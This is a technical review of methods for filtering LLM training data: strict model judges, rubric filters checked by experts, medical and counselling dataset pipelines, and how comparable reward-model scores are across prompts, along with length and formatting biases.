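The finished 8-billion-parameter model averaged 77.4 on five financial and general benchmarks, compared with 71.4 for the Qwen3 model it started from. This gain is weak evidence that the filter helped, because none of Zheng and colleagues' controlled comparisons left out the rating model. They tested how to sample the data, how to weight difficult tasks and whether to add a second training stage. They also don't report the threshold or the retention rate.

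### From 310,000 tool dialogues to 30,000

A developer can also use a strong general model as a very strict judge. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) did this with 310,000 tool-use dialogues that NVIDIA had generated with a language model. Seven rules first removed dialogues with structural faults, such as invalid formatting, speakers in the wrong order, calls that broke the tool's specification, and tool responses that didn't match the calls, which left about 280,000 dialogues.

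GPT-5 then judged whether the calls in each remaining dialogue followed from the user's request, whether anything was ambiguous, and whether the exchange could happen in reality. The prompt told it to be very strict. It judged each dialogue up to six times, twice each at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and one rejection was enough to discard the dialogue. This left 30,000 dialogues, 11% of those that had passed the rules.

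Repeating the check raises recall but lowers precision. If the judge detects a certain defect only half the time and its six attempts are independent, it will catch the defect with probability 1 − 0.5^6, or 98%. But if it wrongly flags a sound dialogue 10% of the time, that dialogue passes all six checks with probability 0.9^6, or only 53%. If it does so 30% of the time, the probability is 12%, close to the share of dialogues that actually passed. In practice the attempts aren't independent, since a judge that flags a dialogue once will tend to flag it again. Even so, the low retention rate doesn't show that nearly nine in ten dialogues were bad.

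Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may discard borderline cases. They report neither a human check of the rejected dialogues nor a model trained on unfiltered ones, so the filter's effect is unknown.

Their other results show that filtered data may add little when a model only imitates it. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 8,000 of the dialogues that passed the filter, then on another 8,000 that were more complex. The second batch raised the score on one multi-turn test from 19.4 to 26.8 but left the score on τ²-Bench, a set of customer service tasks, almost unchanged (18.6 to 18.4). When they instead used the second batch for reinforcement learning, in which the model tries the tasks itself and a judge rewards it for meeting a checklist, the scores rose to 36.5 on the multi-turn test and 26.8 on τ²-Bench.

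### A filter checked by people and by training

*3DCodeFactory* (November 2026) has both checks that *CM2* lacks. In it, Wang, Wen and colleagues built training data for models that write programs to construct 3D scenes. Each example is a trajectory, a full record of the model writing code, looking at the rendered result and making corrections, with more than 400 tool calls on average.

For each task, a language model wrote a rubric, a list of criteria that each earn 0, 0.5 or 1 point. For a hall of mirrors, for instance, the criteria include a gallery with five bays and a vaulted ceiling. Automated agents ran each program, viewed the scene from several angles and tried its interactive controls, so the judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, did not have to rely on reading the code. The judge also rated how stable and attractive the scene was.

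A trajectory had to score at least 0.5 on every applicable measure and at least 0.6 on average. Wang and colleagues collected two passing trajectories per task and kept the better one, which reduced 13,312 trajectories to 5,045. About 61% of the discarded trajectories had passed the thresholds but were the weaker of their pair, so the procedure combines threshold filtering with a small best-of-n selection.

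Three 3D modelling specialists then judged 300 trajectories from 150 tasks without knowing the filter's verdicts, and the majority decided each case. The filter's precision was 87.2% and its recall 91.1%. These results are much better than those of the filters in *RARE*, where close to half of the rejected items were fine.

An earlier version of the filter had a precision of only 74.1%. The researchers had found from a separate set of human ratings that the judge scored scenes with intricate shapes too low, so they raised their visual scores by up to 0.06. As a result, recall fell by only about one point. Many good but complicated scenes must have been just below the cut-off, and this small correction removed much of the bias against hard tasks.

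For the training test, the researchers compared the filtered data with an equal number of unfiltered trajectories, drawn at random for the same tasks.

| Model and training data | BlenderWorld | P3D-Bench | 3DCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, no fine-tuning | 7.16 | 31.93 | 46.40 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, unfiltered | 47.84 | 37.42 | 62.35 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, filtered | 57.91 | 43.22 | 67.80 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, no fine-tuning | 53.02 | 51.63 | 71.32 |
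| Qwen3.8 27B, unfiltered | 63.86 | 55.31 | 71.81 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, filtered | 70.13 | 57.56 | 72.65 |

This control is stricter than ToolRM's because the tasks are the same and only the trajectories differ, whereas ToolRM's ranking also changed which requests stayed in the dataset. The filtered data gave better results in all six comparisons. On BlenderWorld, the larger model gained 10.84 points from the unfiltered data and another 6.27 from filtering. The true effect of filtering may be greater, because most tasks had only two or three trajectories to draw from. If the random draw included the ones the filter had chosen, the two training sets probably shared around 40% of their examples.

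The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the thresholds from the effect of choosing between two passing trajectories. The choice is less reliable, since the filter preferred the same trajectory as the specialists for only 77.3% of the tasks. The training runs also weren't repeated, and the larger model's gain of 0.84 on 3DCodeBench could easily be noise.

The trained models' behaviour suggests how the bad examples hurt performance. On BlenderWorld, the 27-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered data took more turns per task than the one trained on filtered data (a median of 178 against 160) but produced less refined scenes. Its tool calls failed more often (7.8% against 4.3%), and more of its actions were consecutive repeated edits (18.6% against 6.8%). It had apparently learned to keep retrying because trajectories in its training data did so, even though the researchers had excluded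 failed calls and repetitive loops from what it was trained to imitate.

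## Medical and counselling data: expert review and training tests

A layperson may not notice a wrong diagnosis, or a question that a therapist should not ask a patient during a panic attack. Doctors and therapists can notice these errors, but their time is expensive, so developers usually filter medical and counselling data with rules and general language models. Some then ask experts to read a sample of the remaining data. Others test the trained model instead.

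### Web text for continued pretraining

Some medical models go through continued pretraining before supervised fine-tuning. In this stage, the model keeps learning to predict the next token of ordinary documents, now mostly medical ones. A filter for these documents has to find readable, informative text but, unlike a filter for instructions, doesn't have to judge whether a response answers a request.

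Aquila-Med, a Chinese and English model with 7 billion parameters, had both kinds of training. In *Aqulia-Med LLM*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2024) first searched the general training data of their base model, Aquila, for medical documents. GPT-4 labelled the subject of 20,000 documents twice. The researchers kept the 17,000 that got the same label both times and used them to train a small classifier, which then sorted the rest.

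Text rules removed documents that were too short, had too many special characters, or contained toxic or private material. When the researchers read a sample of the remaining documents, they still found advertising, incoherent passages and pages that joined unrelated content. To filter these out, they had GPT-4 rate 20,000 documents twice, from 0 to 6, and dropped those whose two ratings differed by about two points. They trained a small BERT model on the remaining 15,000 to predict the ratings, then kept documents that the model scored above a threshold.

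GPT-4's repeated ratings therefore differed substantially for about a quarter of the documents, which is a good reason not to rely on a single rating. Dropping those documents gives the scorer cleaner training examples. But they are probably the borderline cases, and a scorer trained without them may be least reliable near the threshold, where its accuracy matters most.

Zhao and colleagues trained Aquila first on 60 billion tokens of general text and rule-filtered medical text, then on 20 billion tokens of medical text that had passed the scorer, mixed with synthetic medical instructions. Its score rose by 6.4 points on the medical questions in MMLU and by 2.9 on MedQA, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam. It rose by 0.8 on a third test and fell by about 0.4 on two others. These changes are relative to Aquila without the extra training. Zhao and colleagues didn't train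 a model on unfiltered medical text for comparison, so the gains could come entirely from training on more medical text.

### Two pipelines for medical instructions

For supervised fine-tuning, the same researchers combined six public datasets, including real doctor-patient conversations and text from GPT-3.5. They removed duplicates and unsafe content, then applied DEITA's two small scorers, multiplying the prompt's complexity score by the response's quality score. For conversations, they averaged the scores of the turns instead of adding them.

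They also checked whether the turns of a conversation belong together, the same problem that Akama and colleagues had with film subtitles. Their measure uses a language model's loss, which is high when the model finds a text hard to predict:

context relevance = (loss on a turn, given the earlier turns) / (loss on the turn alone).

Suppose a doctor's reply has a loss of 2.0 on its own. If the earlier turns lower the loss to 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, and the reply probably follows from them. If they raise it to 2.2, the ratio is 1.1, and the reply may belong to another conversation. If they lower it to 0.2, the ratio is 0.1, and the reply probably repeats something already said. A filter based on this ratio therefore needs an upper and a lower limit, but the paper mentions only "a threshold" and gives no value. It also gives no usable retention rate, because it describes the final 320,000 examples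 as a selection from 199,000.

Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2025), in *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs*, tried to keep as much data as they could. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models on about 2 million examples, 80% of them medical, without continued pretraining. Their rules deleted web and email addresses and removed examples without a question or an answer. They also compiled by hand a list of worthless questions, such as "No abstract available", and worthless answers, such as "Erratum" and "President's message", which look like leftovers from journal articles. The list matched 1,436 questions and 2,089 answers.

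The list of answers includes "Unremarkable", which in a radiology report means that the scan looks normal. The same rule could therefore remove correct answers from another dataset.

The researchers repaired examples when only the layout was wrong. They reduced 1,037 untidy multiple-choice answers to the chosen option. To find near-copies, they set a similarity threshold of 0.72 for single exchanges and a stricter 0.77 for conversations, because conversations had produced too many false matches. A 34-billion-parameter language model then flagged examples that resembled test questions. Finally, the researchers dropped the 10% of examples with the lowest DEITA scores, along with any that the scorers couldn't rate.

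The paper prints a random sample of 15 examples that this last step removed, which is rare and useful. Some are clearly broken. One has four answer options but no question. Another is meant to explain what to drink to avoid blood clots but is missing the sentence that names the drinks to avoid. Others are fine, including a full paragraph on elbow injuries and a correct explanation of which nerve runs near the inferior thyroid artery.

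Several more are exam questions with only a letter or a word as the answer. Losing some of these examples may not matter much, because the researchers had also used Llama 3.1 70B to turn short answers into full explanations for more than 180,000 exam questions.

On medical exam questions, the four Aloe models scored on average 0.1 to 3.4 points higher than the instruction-tuned versions that Meta and Alibaba released. But Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues had merged their models' weights with those official versions and then trained the result on preference pairs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any filter.

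### Correct answers and difficult questions

*KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* (2025) includes a small experiment that isolates the effect of data selection. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 40,000 medical questions with step-by-step reasoning, and on two filtered versions of the same set. One version kept only examples whose reasoning led to a verified correct answer, and the other kept questions selected by difficulty. The table shows accuracy on five medical benchmarks.

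| Training data | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA | MMLU-Pro | MedXpertQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 55.48 | 62.61 | 71.17 | 59.11 | 15.57 | 52.79 |
| Verified answers | 55.33 | 63.34 | 71.03 | 58.70 | 14.70 | 52.62 |
| Selected by difficulty | 52.43 | 57.63 | 65.10 | 57.39 | 13.83 | 49.28 |

Keeping only verified answers made almost no difference. The paper doesn't report how many examples each filter kept, and if nearly all the reasoning already led to the right answer, the first two rows come from nearly the same data. If the filter did remove many examples, the result could be useful, since a smaller dataset costs less to train on.

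Selecting by difficulty lowered accuracy on every benchmark, by 1.7 to 6.1 points. The researchers conclude that correct facts matter most in medicine, whereas selecting by difficulty can help in mathematics. The results don't really support this, because verifying the answers didn't raise accuracy, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the difficult examples were less accurate than the rest. A simpler explanation is that medical exams test many separate facts, and a smaller set of questions covers fewer of them. The paper doesn't include a random-subset control, which would have tested this explanation.

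Reasoning that reaches a correct final answer can also be medically unsound. The researchers had GPT-4o compare each step of the trained models' reasoning with medical textbooks. For the model trained on all the examples, an average of 63.4% of the steps agreed with the textbooks. The researchers don't report this figure for the two filtered versions. Filtering for correctness might well improve it even where exam scores stay the same.

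### Filtering examples of medical errors

In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) present MedVAL, a method for training a model to check medical text written by another model. For example, given a radiology report and a summary of it, the trained model looks for factual errors in the summary and assigns one of four risk levels.

To make training data, a generator model writes two outputs for each of 2,000 inputs. One should be accurate. For the other, the prompt asks for errors of a randomly chosen severity, δ, which can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A validator model then rates both outputs on the same scale. If c is its rating of the accurate output and f its rating of the flawed one, the pair's score is:

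score = 1 − [c² + (f − δ)² + (f − c − δ)²] / 6.

The score is 1 if the validator's ratings match the requested severity exactly. The researchers kept pairs that scored at least 0.9. Suppose the prompt asks for errors of severity 2/3, and the validator rates the accurate output 0 and the flawed one 1/3. The sum in brackets is 0 + 1/9 + 1/9 and the score is 0.96, so they would keep the pair. If the prompt had asked for severity 1, the sum would be 0 + 4/9 + 4/9 and the score 0.85, so they would discard it.

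The filter thus allows a mismatch of one level but not two. A one-level mismatch can determine whether a doctor must review a text, because the researchers' scheme requires review at the third risk level but not at the second.

Twelve physicians graded 840 outputs to create the test set, so the test doesn't depend on the model that filtered the data. No physician took part in the filtering. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number for each risk level, averaged over the levels and tasks. "Own data" means the model being trained also generated and rated the examples.

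| Model | Before training | Own data, filtered | GPT-4o's data, unfiltered | GPT-4o's data, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.8 | 22.1 | 33.4 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 | 29.1 | 43.8 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42.8 | 43.3 | 51.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.4 | 50.4 | 49.5 | 54.0 |

The most striking result came from training Llama 3.2 3B on its own data. The filter kept only 3% of the examples, from about 60 of the 2,000 inputs. Training on these raised F1 from 12.8% to 22.1%, while training on the unfiltered data raised it only to 13.6%.

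These scores are very low, though. Given how the physicians graded the test set, a model that always assigned the lowest risk level would score about 14%, and one that guessed at random about 24%. Training on the filtered data therefore raised the model from roughly the score of a constant answer to slightly below that of random guessing. Before training, it had flagged only 8.6% of the unsafe texts. The few examples that passed the filter may mainly have taught it to use the higher risk levels at all.

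The results with GPT-4o's data are better evidence. The filter kept 57% of that data, and all four models scored higher when trained on the filtered data than on the full set, by 1.6 to 9.5 points. Aali and colleagues did not test a random 57% of the data for comparison. Using less data can itself help, as it did by 2.7 points in one of the Alpaca experiments. An effect of that size could explain Qwen's gain of 1.6 points, but probably not Llama 3.2 3B's gain of 9.5.

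For the three open models, switching to GPT-4o's data helped much more than filtering did. A better generator also helped more than filtering in the CuratorKIT experiments. GPT-4o mini, however, did slightly better with its own filtered data than with GPT-4o's unfiltered data.

### Therapy rating scales as filters

A research group at POSTECH, a South Korean university, has used GPT-4o to rate synthetic counselling dialogues, which have no exam answers to check against. GPT-4o applied one of the rating scales that supervisors use to judge therapists' sessions.

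In *PanicToCalm*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2025) built training data for a model that helps people during panic attacks. They took descriptions of panic attacks from Reddit, removed personal information and varied the settings, which gave 9,997 client profiles. GPT-4o mini then wrote dialogues in which a counsellor gets the client to a safe place, calms them down and encourages them to seek further help.

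A format and length rule, which limited each utterance to 100 words, removed 5.92% of the dialogues. GPT-4o then rated the rest from 1 to 5 on empathy, clarity, emotional fit, directive support and encouragement. Dialogues that scored 3 or lower on any of the five were removed, but these made up only 2.42% of the data. The final set has 8,263 dialogues.

For *PSY-STEP*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) created dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a therapist helps the client to notice and question automatic negative thoughts. GPT-4o rated each dialogue on a six-point version of the therapy scale, and the researchers discarded those that scored 4 or lower on any item. They also discarded dialogues in which the counsellor skipped steps of the treatment plan or took them out of order. Together, these filters kept 6,425 dialogues (67.71%).

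*DiaCBT* (2025), another dataset based on cognitive behavioural therapy, used manual screening instead, keeping 2,613 of 3,600 dialogue segments (73%). That is close to the retention rate in *PSY-STEP*, but people and GPT-4o might still reject different dialogues.

### Expert ratings of the kept dialogues

Professionals gave both POSTECH datasets good ratings. Three mental health professionals rated 100 of the kept panic dialogues, and the average scores on the five qualities ranged from 3.75 to 4.17 out of 5. For *PSY-STEP*, three professionals rated 130 kept dialogues on six criteria, such as how well the counsellor brought out the client's automatic thoughts, and the averages ranged from 4.83 to 4.96 out of 5.

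These ratings are evidence that the dialogues are good, but not that the filter improved the dataset. GPT-4o mini may have written good dialogues from the start, including the third that *PSY-STEP* discarded. If those would also have averaged 4.9, the filter only made the dataset smaller. If they would have averaged 3.5, the filter raised the average from about 4.4 to 4.9. The experts' ratings of the kept dialogues would be the same in both cases.

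The two sets of ratings also don't show that the stricter filter worked better, because the experts used different criteria for different kinds of dialogue and the research group had changed how it generated the dialogues.

However, a review of kept dialogues can show what a filter missed, as the panic ratings do. The filter was meant to remove every dialogue with a 3 or lower on any quality, yet 37% of the experts' ratings for emotional fit and 30% of those for clarity were 3 or lower. If the experts had applied the filter's rule, they would have rejected the dialogues they read at least 37% of the time. GPT-4o rejected about 2%. Either GPT-4o rates these dialogues too generously, or a 3 from an expert, which the scale describes as "fair", means something better than a 3 from GPT-4o. In both cases, the filter was more lenient than its rule suggests.

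### Adding the discarded dialogues

A better review would mix kept and discarded dialogues and hide the filter's verdicts, because experts who know that a dialogue failed the filter will tend to look for faults in it. The three specialists who checked the 3D trajectories for *3DCodeFactory* worked this way.

Such a review need not involve more reading. Suppose the *PSY-STEP* experts had read 65 kept and 65 discarded dialogues instead of 130 kept ones, and had found 3 of the kept and 26 of the discarded ones unacceptable. The filter's precision would be 40%. To estimate its recall, we have to weight the two samples, because the filter kept about two thirds of the data. Unacceptable dialogues that the filter caught would make up 32.3% × 40% = 12.9% of the original set, and those it missed would make up 67.7% × 4.6% = 3.1%. Recall would then be about 81%. The filter would be much better than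 removing dialogues at random, which would have a precision of 16%. But about 1,800 of the roughly 3,060 discarded dialogues would have been acceptable, and the developers could decide whether the filtering was worth that loss.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, *PanicToCalm* had three people rate the 100 kept dialogues and 30 "filtered examples", apparently dialogues the filter had discarded. Comparing the two groups' average ratings would have been most informative, but the paper reports only how well the raters agreed. It also doesn't mention whether the raters knew which dialogues had failed.

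Agreement among the three people was 0.861, where 1 is perfect, and 0.828 with GPT-4o as a fourth rater. This measure penalizes small differences only slightly. On a five-point scale, two ratings one point apart count as 94% agreement. But the difference between a 3 and a 4 decided whether a dialogue stayed in the dataset, so GPT-4o could agree well with the experts by this measure and still differ from them on which dialogues to keep in many cases.

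Even a well-designed expert review reflects only what experts value. Another part of the panic study compared the trained counselling model with GPT-4o. Three people with a counselling background preferred the trained model in 66% of comparisons and GPT-4o in 30%. Three people who had lived with panic or anxiety disorders preferred the two models about equally often (41.7% and 42.3%), and their preferences depended more on empathy. The different questions may explain part of the gap, since the first group judged which response was more appropriate and the second group judged which they would want during an attack. Still, a filter tuned to match professionals' preferences could remove dialogues that clients would have found comforting.

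Neither paper's main experiments include a model trained on unfiltered dialogues. This matters little for the panic data, because removing about 2% of the examples is unlikely to have a measurable effect. The comparison would have been more useful for *PSY-STEP*, whose filters removed almost a third. The researchers could have trained a second model on 6,425 dialogues drawn at random from the original 9,500 or so, and compared it with the model trained on the filtered dialogues. They would also have needed a judge other than GPT-4o, because it graded the trained models on the same therapy scale that it had used to filter their training data. The professionals who compared the finished model with its competitors could have judged these two models too.

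## HelpSteer: whether reward scores can be compared across prompts

The reward filters in MoDS, Llama 3 and ToolRM either ranked responses to thousands of different prompts on a single scale or applied one cut-off to all of them. Either approach makes sense only if a score of 2 for a recipe means roughly the same as a score of 2 for legal advice. The usual way of training reward models doesn't guarantee that.

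*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how well such filters work in practice. Its main test used HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated the helpfulness of model responses from 0 to 4.

### Adding a constant to one prompt's scores

Suppose a reward model gives two responses to prompt A scores of 2.0 and 1.5, and two responses to prompt B scores of 0.5 and 0.1. A developer who keeps the top half keeps both responses to A. Adding 2 to both scores for B raises them to 2.5 and 2.1, so the developer keeps both responses to B instead, although the order within each prompt has not changed. A threshold of 1 would keep two responses before the change and all four after it.

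Training on preference pairs can't distinguish these two sets of scores, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt. Best-of-n selection picks the same response to each prompt either way. Benchmarks such as RewardBench can't detect the difference, because they test whether a model scores the better response higher than other responses to the same prompt.

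A reward model trained to predict ratings, like the MDCure scorer, has a fixed scale, because training would correct scores that were two points too high.

Preference training doesn't determine the overall level of each prompt's scores, but the resulting offsets between prompts aren't necessarily random. The same network scores every prompt, so if it responds to the same signs of quality in each, its scores may still be roughly comparable across prompts.

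### What the raw scores selected

The main test used 378 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, and one person had rated each response. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored all 1,512 responses with six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on preference pairs and three on ratings. For each model, they averaged the human ratings of the 454 highest-scoring responses (30%).

The averages ranged from 3.20 to 3.33. Random selection would give 2.83, and sorting by the human ratings themselves gives 3.73, so the reward scores achieved between two fifths and just over half of the possible gain. Aiming for 3.73 is unrealistic because sorting by a single person's ratings also favours responses that happened to get a generous rater.

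The three models trained on ratings selected slightly better responses (3.28 to 3.33) than the three trained on preferences (3.20 to 3.27). However, the two best, ArmoRM and DPA, were trained partly on HelpSteer data, which may have given them an advantage.

*Poolwise* also works out how much of the gap to the upper bound comes from choosing between prompts and how much from ordering responses within them. If ArmoRM still ordered the responses to each prompt, but the human ratings determined how many to take from each, the average would rise from 3.33 to 3.69. Correcting the order within prompts as well would add only another 0.04. Across all six models, choosing better between prompts could add 0.36 to 0.48 points, and ordering better within prompts about 0.04 to 0.06.

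This calculation slightly overstates how much the choice between prompts matters, because someone who knows the ratings can also avoid prompts where the reward model ranks the responses in the wrong order. Even so, the ability that reward benchmarks test, ranking responses to the same prompt, was clearly not what limited these selections.

### Subtracting each prompt's average

If the offsets were arbitrary, removing them should improve the selection. To test this, the researchers had two small language models write twelve other responses to each prompt. They scored these with the same reward model and subtracted their average score from the score of each of the four original responses. This keeps the order within each prompt but removes differences in the overall score level between prompts.

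The selections got worse for all six models.

| Reward model | Learned from | Average rating, raw scores | Average rating, prompt average subtracted | Selected responses replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | Preferences | 3.27 | 2.94 | 50% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | Preferences | 3.24 | 2.98 | 50% |
| Tulu 3 | Preferences | 3.20 | 3.06 | 38% |
| URM | Ratings | 3.28 | 3.13 | 31% |
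| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.33 | 3.20 | 28% |
| DPA | Ratings | 3.31 | 3.25 | 23% |

The loss is the share of responses replaced times the difference in average rating between the new responses and the old ones. For Skywork V2, the new responses averaged 2.65 and the old ones 3.31, which gives 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33.

Subtracting each prompt's average hurts because some prompts have better responses than others. Suppose all four responses to an easy question have a rating of 4, and the responses to a hard one have ratings of 2, 1, 1 and 0. Even with a perfect scorer, the subtraction turns the scores for the easy question into 0 and those for the hard one into 1, 0, 0 and −1, so the response rated 2 ranks above those rated 4. In the experiment, the selections shifted the same way, with 29 to 102 fewer responses from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses.

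The raw scores exaggerate the differences between prompts. On HelpSteer, 45% to 65% of the variation in reward scores was between prompts, compared with 26% for human ratings. Removing only part of each prompt's offset did not clearly beat the raw scores, and neither did several ways of fitting the scores to human ratings on half the prompts and testing on the other half.

Subtraction should work better on HelpSteer2, a later dataset with two responses per prompt, because its human ratings show almost no consistent difference between prompts. From each response's score, the researchers subtracted the score of the other response to the same prompt. This lowered the share of selected responses that people had rated below the alternative from 21% to 27% down to 10% to 18%. But the average rating of the selected responses still fell for all six models, by 0.01 to 0.24 points. This may be partly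 because a single score is a noisy estimate of a prompt's typical score.

The result also held for other measures of quality. In a test with 500 news articles and eight summaries of each, the summaries selected after subtraction contained a smaller share of the key facts for five of the six models, though one of those drops was within the margin of error. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses follow precise instructions, the pass rate fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. Two model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also selected lower-rated HelpSteer responses after subtraction.

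Raw scores were less reliable for setting a threshold to reuse on new data. Thresholds that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same thresholds kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. Some of the increase may reflect better responses in the newer dataset, but a developer who reuses a published threshold could still end up with twice as much data as expected. Atla Selene Mini avoided this problem by setting a separate threshold for each source.

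### The best ranker did not select the best set

The six reward models differ in many ways besides what they learned from. To isolate the effect of the training target, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained their own reward models from Qwen3, at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, on HelpSteer ratings. The average squared error on one prompt's responses splits into two parts:

error = (error in the differences between responses) + (mean score − mean rating)².

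Suppose people rated two responses 3 and 1, and the model predicts 2 and 0. The predicted gap between the responses is correct, so the first part is 0. The predictions average 1 and the ratings average 2, so the second part is (1 − 2)² = 1.

The researchers trained one version of the model on both parts, a second on only the first part, and a third on both parts with the mean ratings shuffled among the prompts. The second version's training taught it differences within prompts but not the right level. They trained each version five times and tested it on 1,123 new prompts. In the table, ranking accuracy is the share of same-prompt pairs that the model put in the same order as the human ratings.

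| Model size and training target | Ranking accuracy | Average rating of the selected 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, correct means | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| 1.7B, shuffled means | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| 1.7B, no means | 76.1% | 3.226 |
| 0.6B, correct means | 73.4% | 3.297 |
| 0.6B, shuffled means | 73.7% | 3.175 |
| 0.6B, no means | 74.2% | 3.202 |

At both sizes, the version trained without means ranked responses best but selected a lower-rated set than the version with correct means. Random selection gives 2.85, so at 1.7 billion parameters the correct means increased the gain over random selection by nearly a third. The version with correct means selected the higher-rated set in all five pairs of runs at each size. Ranking accuracy differed by less than one point, so the main lesson is that two models can rank responses almost equally well and still differ noticeably as filters.

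The difference from ordinary preference training was larger. Among 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on HelpSteer2 pairs, the one that learned the ratings selected a set rated 0.18 points higher than the one that learned only which response people preferred. When the models picked the best of four responses to the same prompt, their results differed by 0.016 points, well within the margin of error.

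This also raises a doubt about ToolRM's extra loss term, which pulls the midpoint between the scores of a right and a wrong call towards zero for every request. A common midpoint is reasonable when every request has one right and one wrong call, as in ToolRM's pairs. But if some requests have only good calls and others only bad ones, the term could remove useful information, much as subtracting the average did.

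### High ratings are not the same as good training data

*Poolwise* measures the ratings of the selected responses, not the behaviour of a model trained on them. Raw scores favour prompts that tend to get good answers, which may well be the easy ones. When a strict code filter removed too many hard prompts from the Llama 3 data, the trained model got worse. Subtracting each prompt's average score keeps more of the prompts with poor responses, so it might produce a better model even though the selected responses have lower ratings.

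The raw scores also vary with prompt length, much more than human ratings do. On HelpSteer2, the researchers compared the longer half of the prompts, which were largely conversations with several turns, with the shorter half. All 17 scorers gave lower scores to responses in the longer half, by 0.21 to 0.73 standard deviations, while the human ratings differed by only 0.06. A reward filter on mixed data might therefore discard conversations too often.

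A small training test in the appendix can't show which scores select better data, because training had no measurable effect. The researchers selected 30% of a preference dataset using raw scores and 30% using scores with each prompt's average subtracted. The two selections shared fewer than half of their examples. Models trained on them were indistinguishable to two model judges, and neither beat the untrained model, winning 50% to 51% of comparisons against it.

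### Benchmark rank is a poor guide to training value

In *Poolwise*, choosing the scorer with the highest RewardBench accuracy out of nine gave a selection rated at least 0.04 points below the best one, which is a small loss. Other work has found larger problems when developers train models with the scores.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, needed a scorer to pick the better response in each preference pair. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored higher on RewardBench 2 than the model judge they were considering, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. But in early experiments, using the reward model's scores made the fine-tuned models significantly worse, so they chose the judge. They give no figures for this comparison. Offsets between prompts can't explain the failure, because the scorer only had to compare responses to the same prompt. The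 result is also hard to reconcile with the high correlation that the benchmark's developers reported between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-n results.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) report a similar case in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They used reward models to pick the best and worst of five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained Llama 3 8B on those pairs. INF, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, got 96.6% of RewardBench pairs right, and FsfairX, about a tenth of its size, got 86.7%. Yet the models trained on their choices won almost the same share of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, 49.6% for INF and 49.7% for FsfairX. On MT-Bench, FsfairX's model scored higher, 7.64 against 7.42. INF's model did better only on the win rate adjusted for answer length, 40.6% against 37.8%.

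### Length and formatting bias

A reward model can do well on a benchmark and still give high scores for the wrong reasons. Shinoda and colleagues describe a case where a user asks why leaves change colour in autumn. One response is short and correct, while the other has bold text and several long paragraphs and invents an "autumn hormone". FsfairX scored the false response −3.031 and the correct one −3.047. These scores are almost a tie under the Bradley–Terry formula, but best-of-n selection would still put the false response in the dataset, and a threshold would almost certainly keep both or neither.

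To measure such biases, the researchers split benchmark pairs by whether the better response had more or less of some surface feature. FsfairX was right 95% of the time when the better response was longer and 78% of the time when it was shorter. It was right 91% of the time when the better response had more exclamation marks and 71% of the time when it had fewer. GRM, a smaller reward model, was about equally accurate whether the better response was longer or shorter, but it also did worse when the better response had fewer exclamation marks.

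Because of these preferences, a filter choosing among equally good responses keeps more of the long and heavily formatted ones, and fine-tuning then teaches the model to write in that style. Some developers choose long responses on purpose, but here the selection is accidental. In Shinoda and colleagues' experiments with preference pairs, training on FsfairX's choices made Llama 3's answers 20% longer and Gemma 2's 28% longer. Some of the extra text may have been useful, since both models also won more comparisons.

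Length bias could also create offsets between prompts by favouring questions that call for long answers, but *Poolwise* found this to be a minor factor. Removing the effect of response length reduced the share of score variation that lies between HelpSteer2 prompts by at most five percentage points.

A biased score can do more damage as the filter gets stricter, since a larger share of the examples that pass may do so because of the bias. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Gao found that filtering web pages too aggressively made a GPT-like model worse on many tasks. Gao suggested that selecting very hard for a proxy for quality eventually harms quality itself. These experiments used pretraining data, but the same problem could arise with reward scores, which are also a proxy for quality.

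### Correcting one bias at a time

The simplest correction for length bias is to subtract a small amount from the score for every character in the response. A more elaborate one estimates how the score typically changes with length and subtracts that trend. Shinoda and colleagues compared both with their own method, which finds the neurons in a reward model whose activity varies with length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. It then fixes those neurons at their median values, changing less than 2% of the network.

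The table shows the accuracy of FsfairX on RM-Bench, which tests reward models on responses in different styles. The overall score also includes an intermediate set of pairs.

| Version of FsfairX | Better response is more elaborate | Better response is plainer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Length trend removed | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
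| Neurons fixed | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Removing the length trend reversed the bias and left overall accuracy unchanged. The length penalty struck a better balance. Fixing the neurons avoided a trade-off partly because it hardly changed anything on this test.

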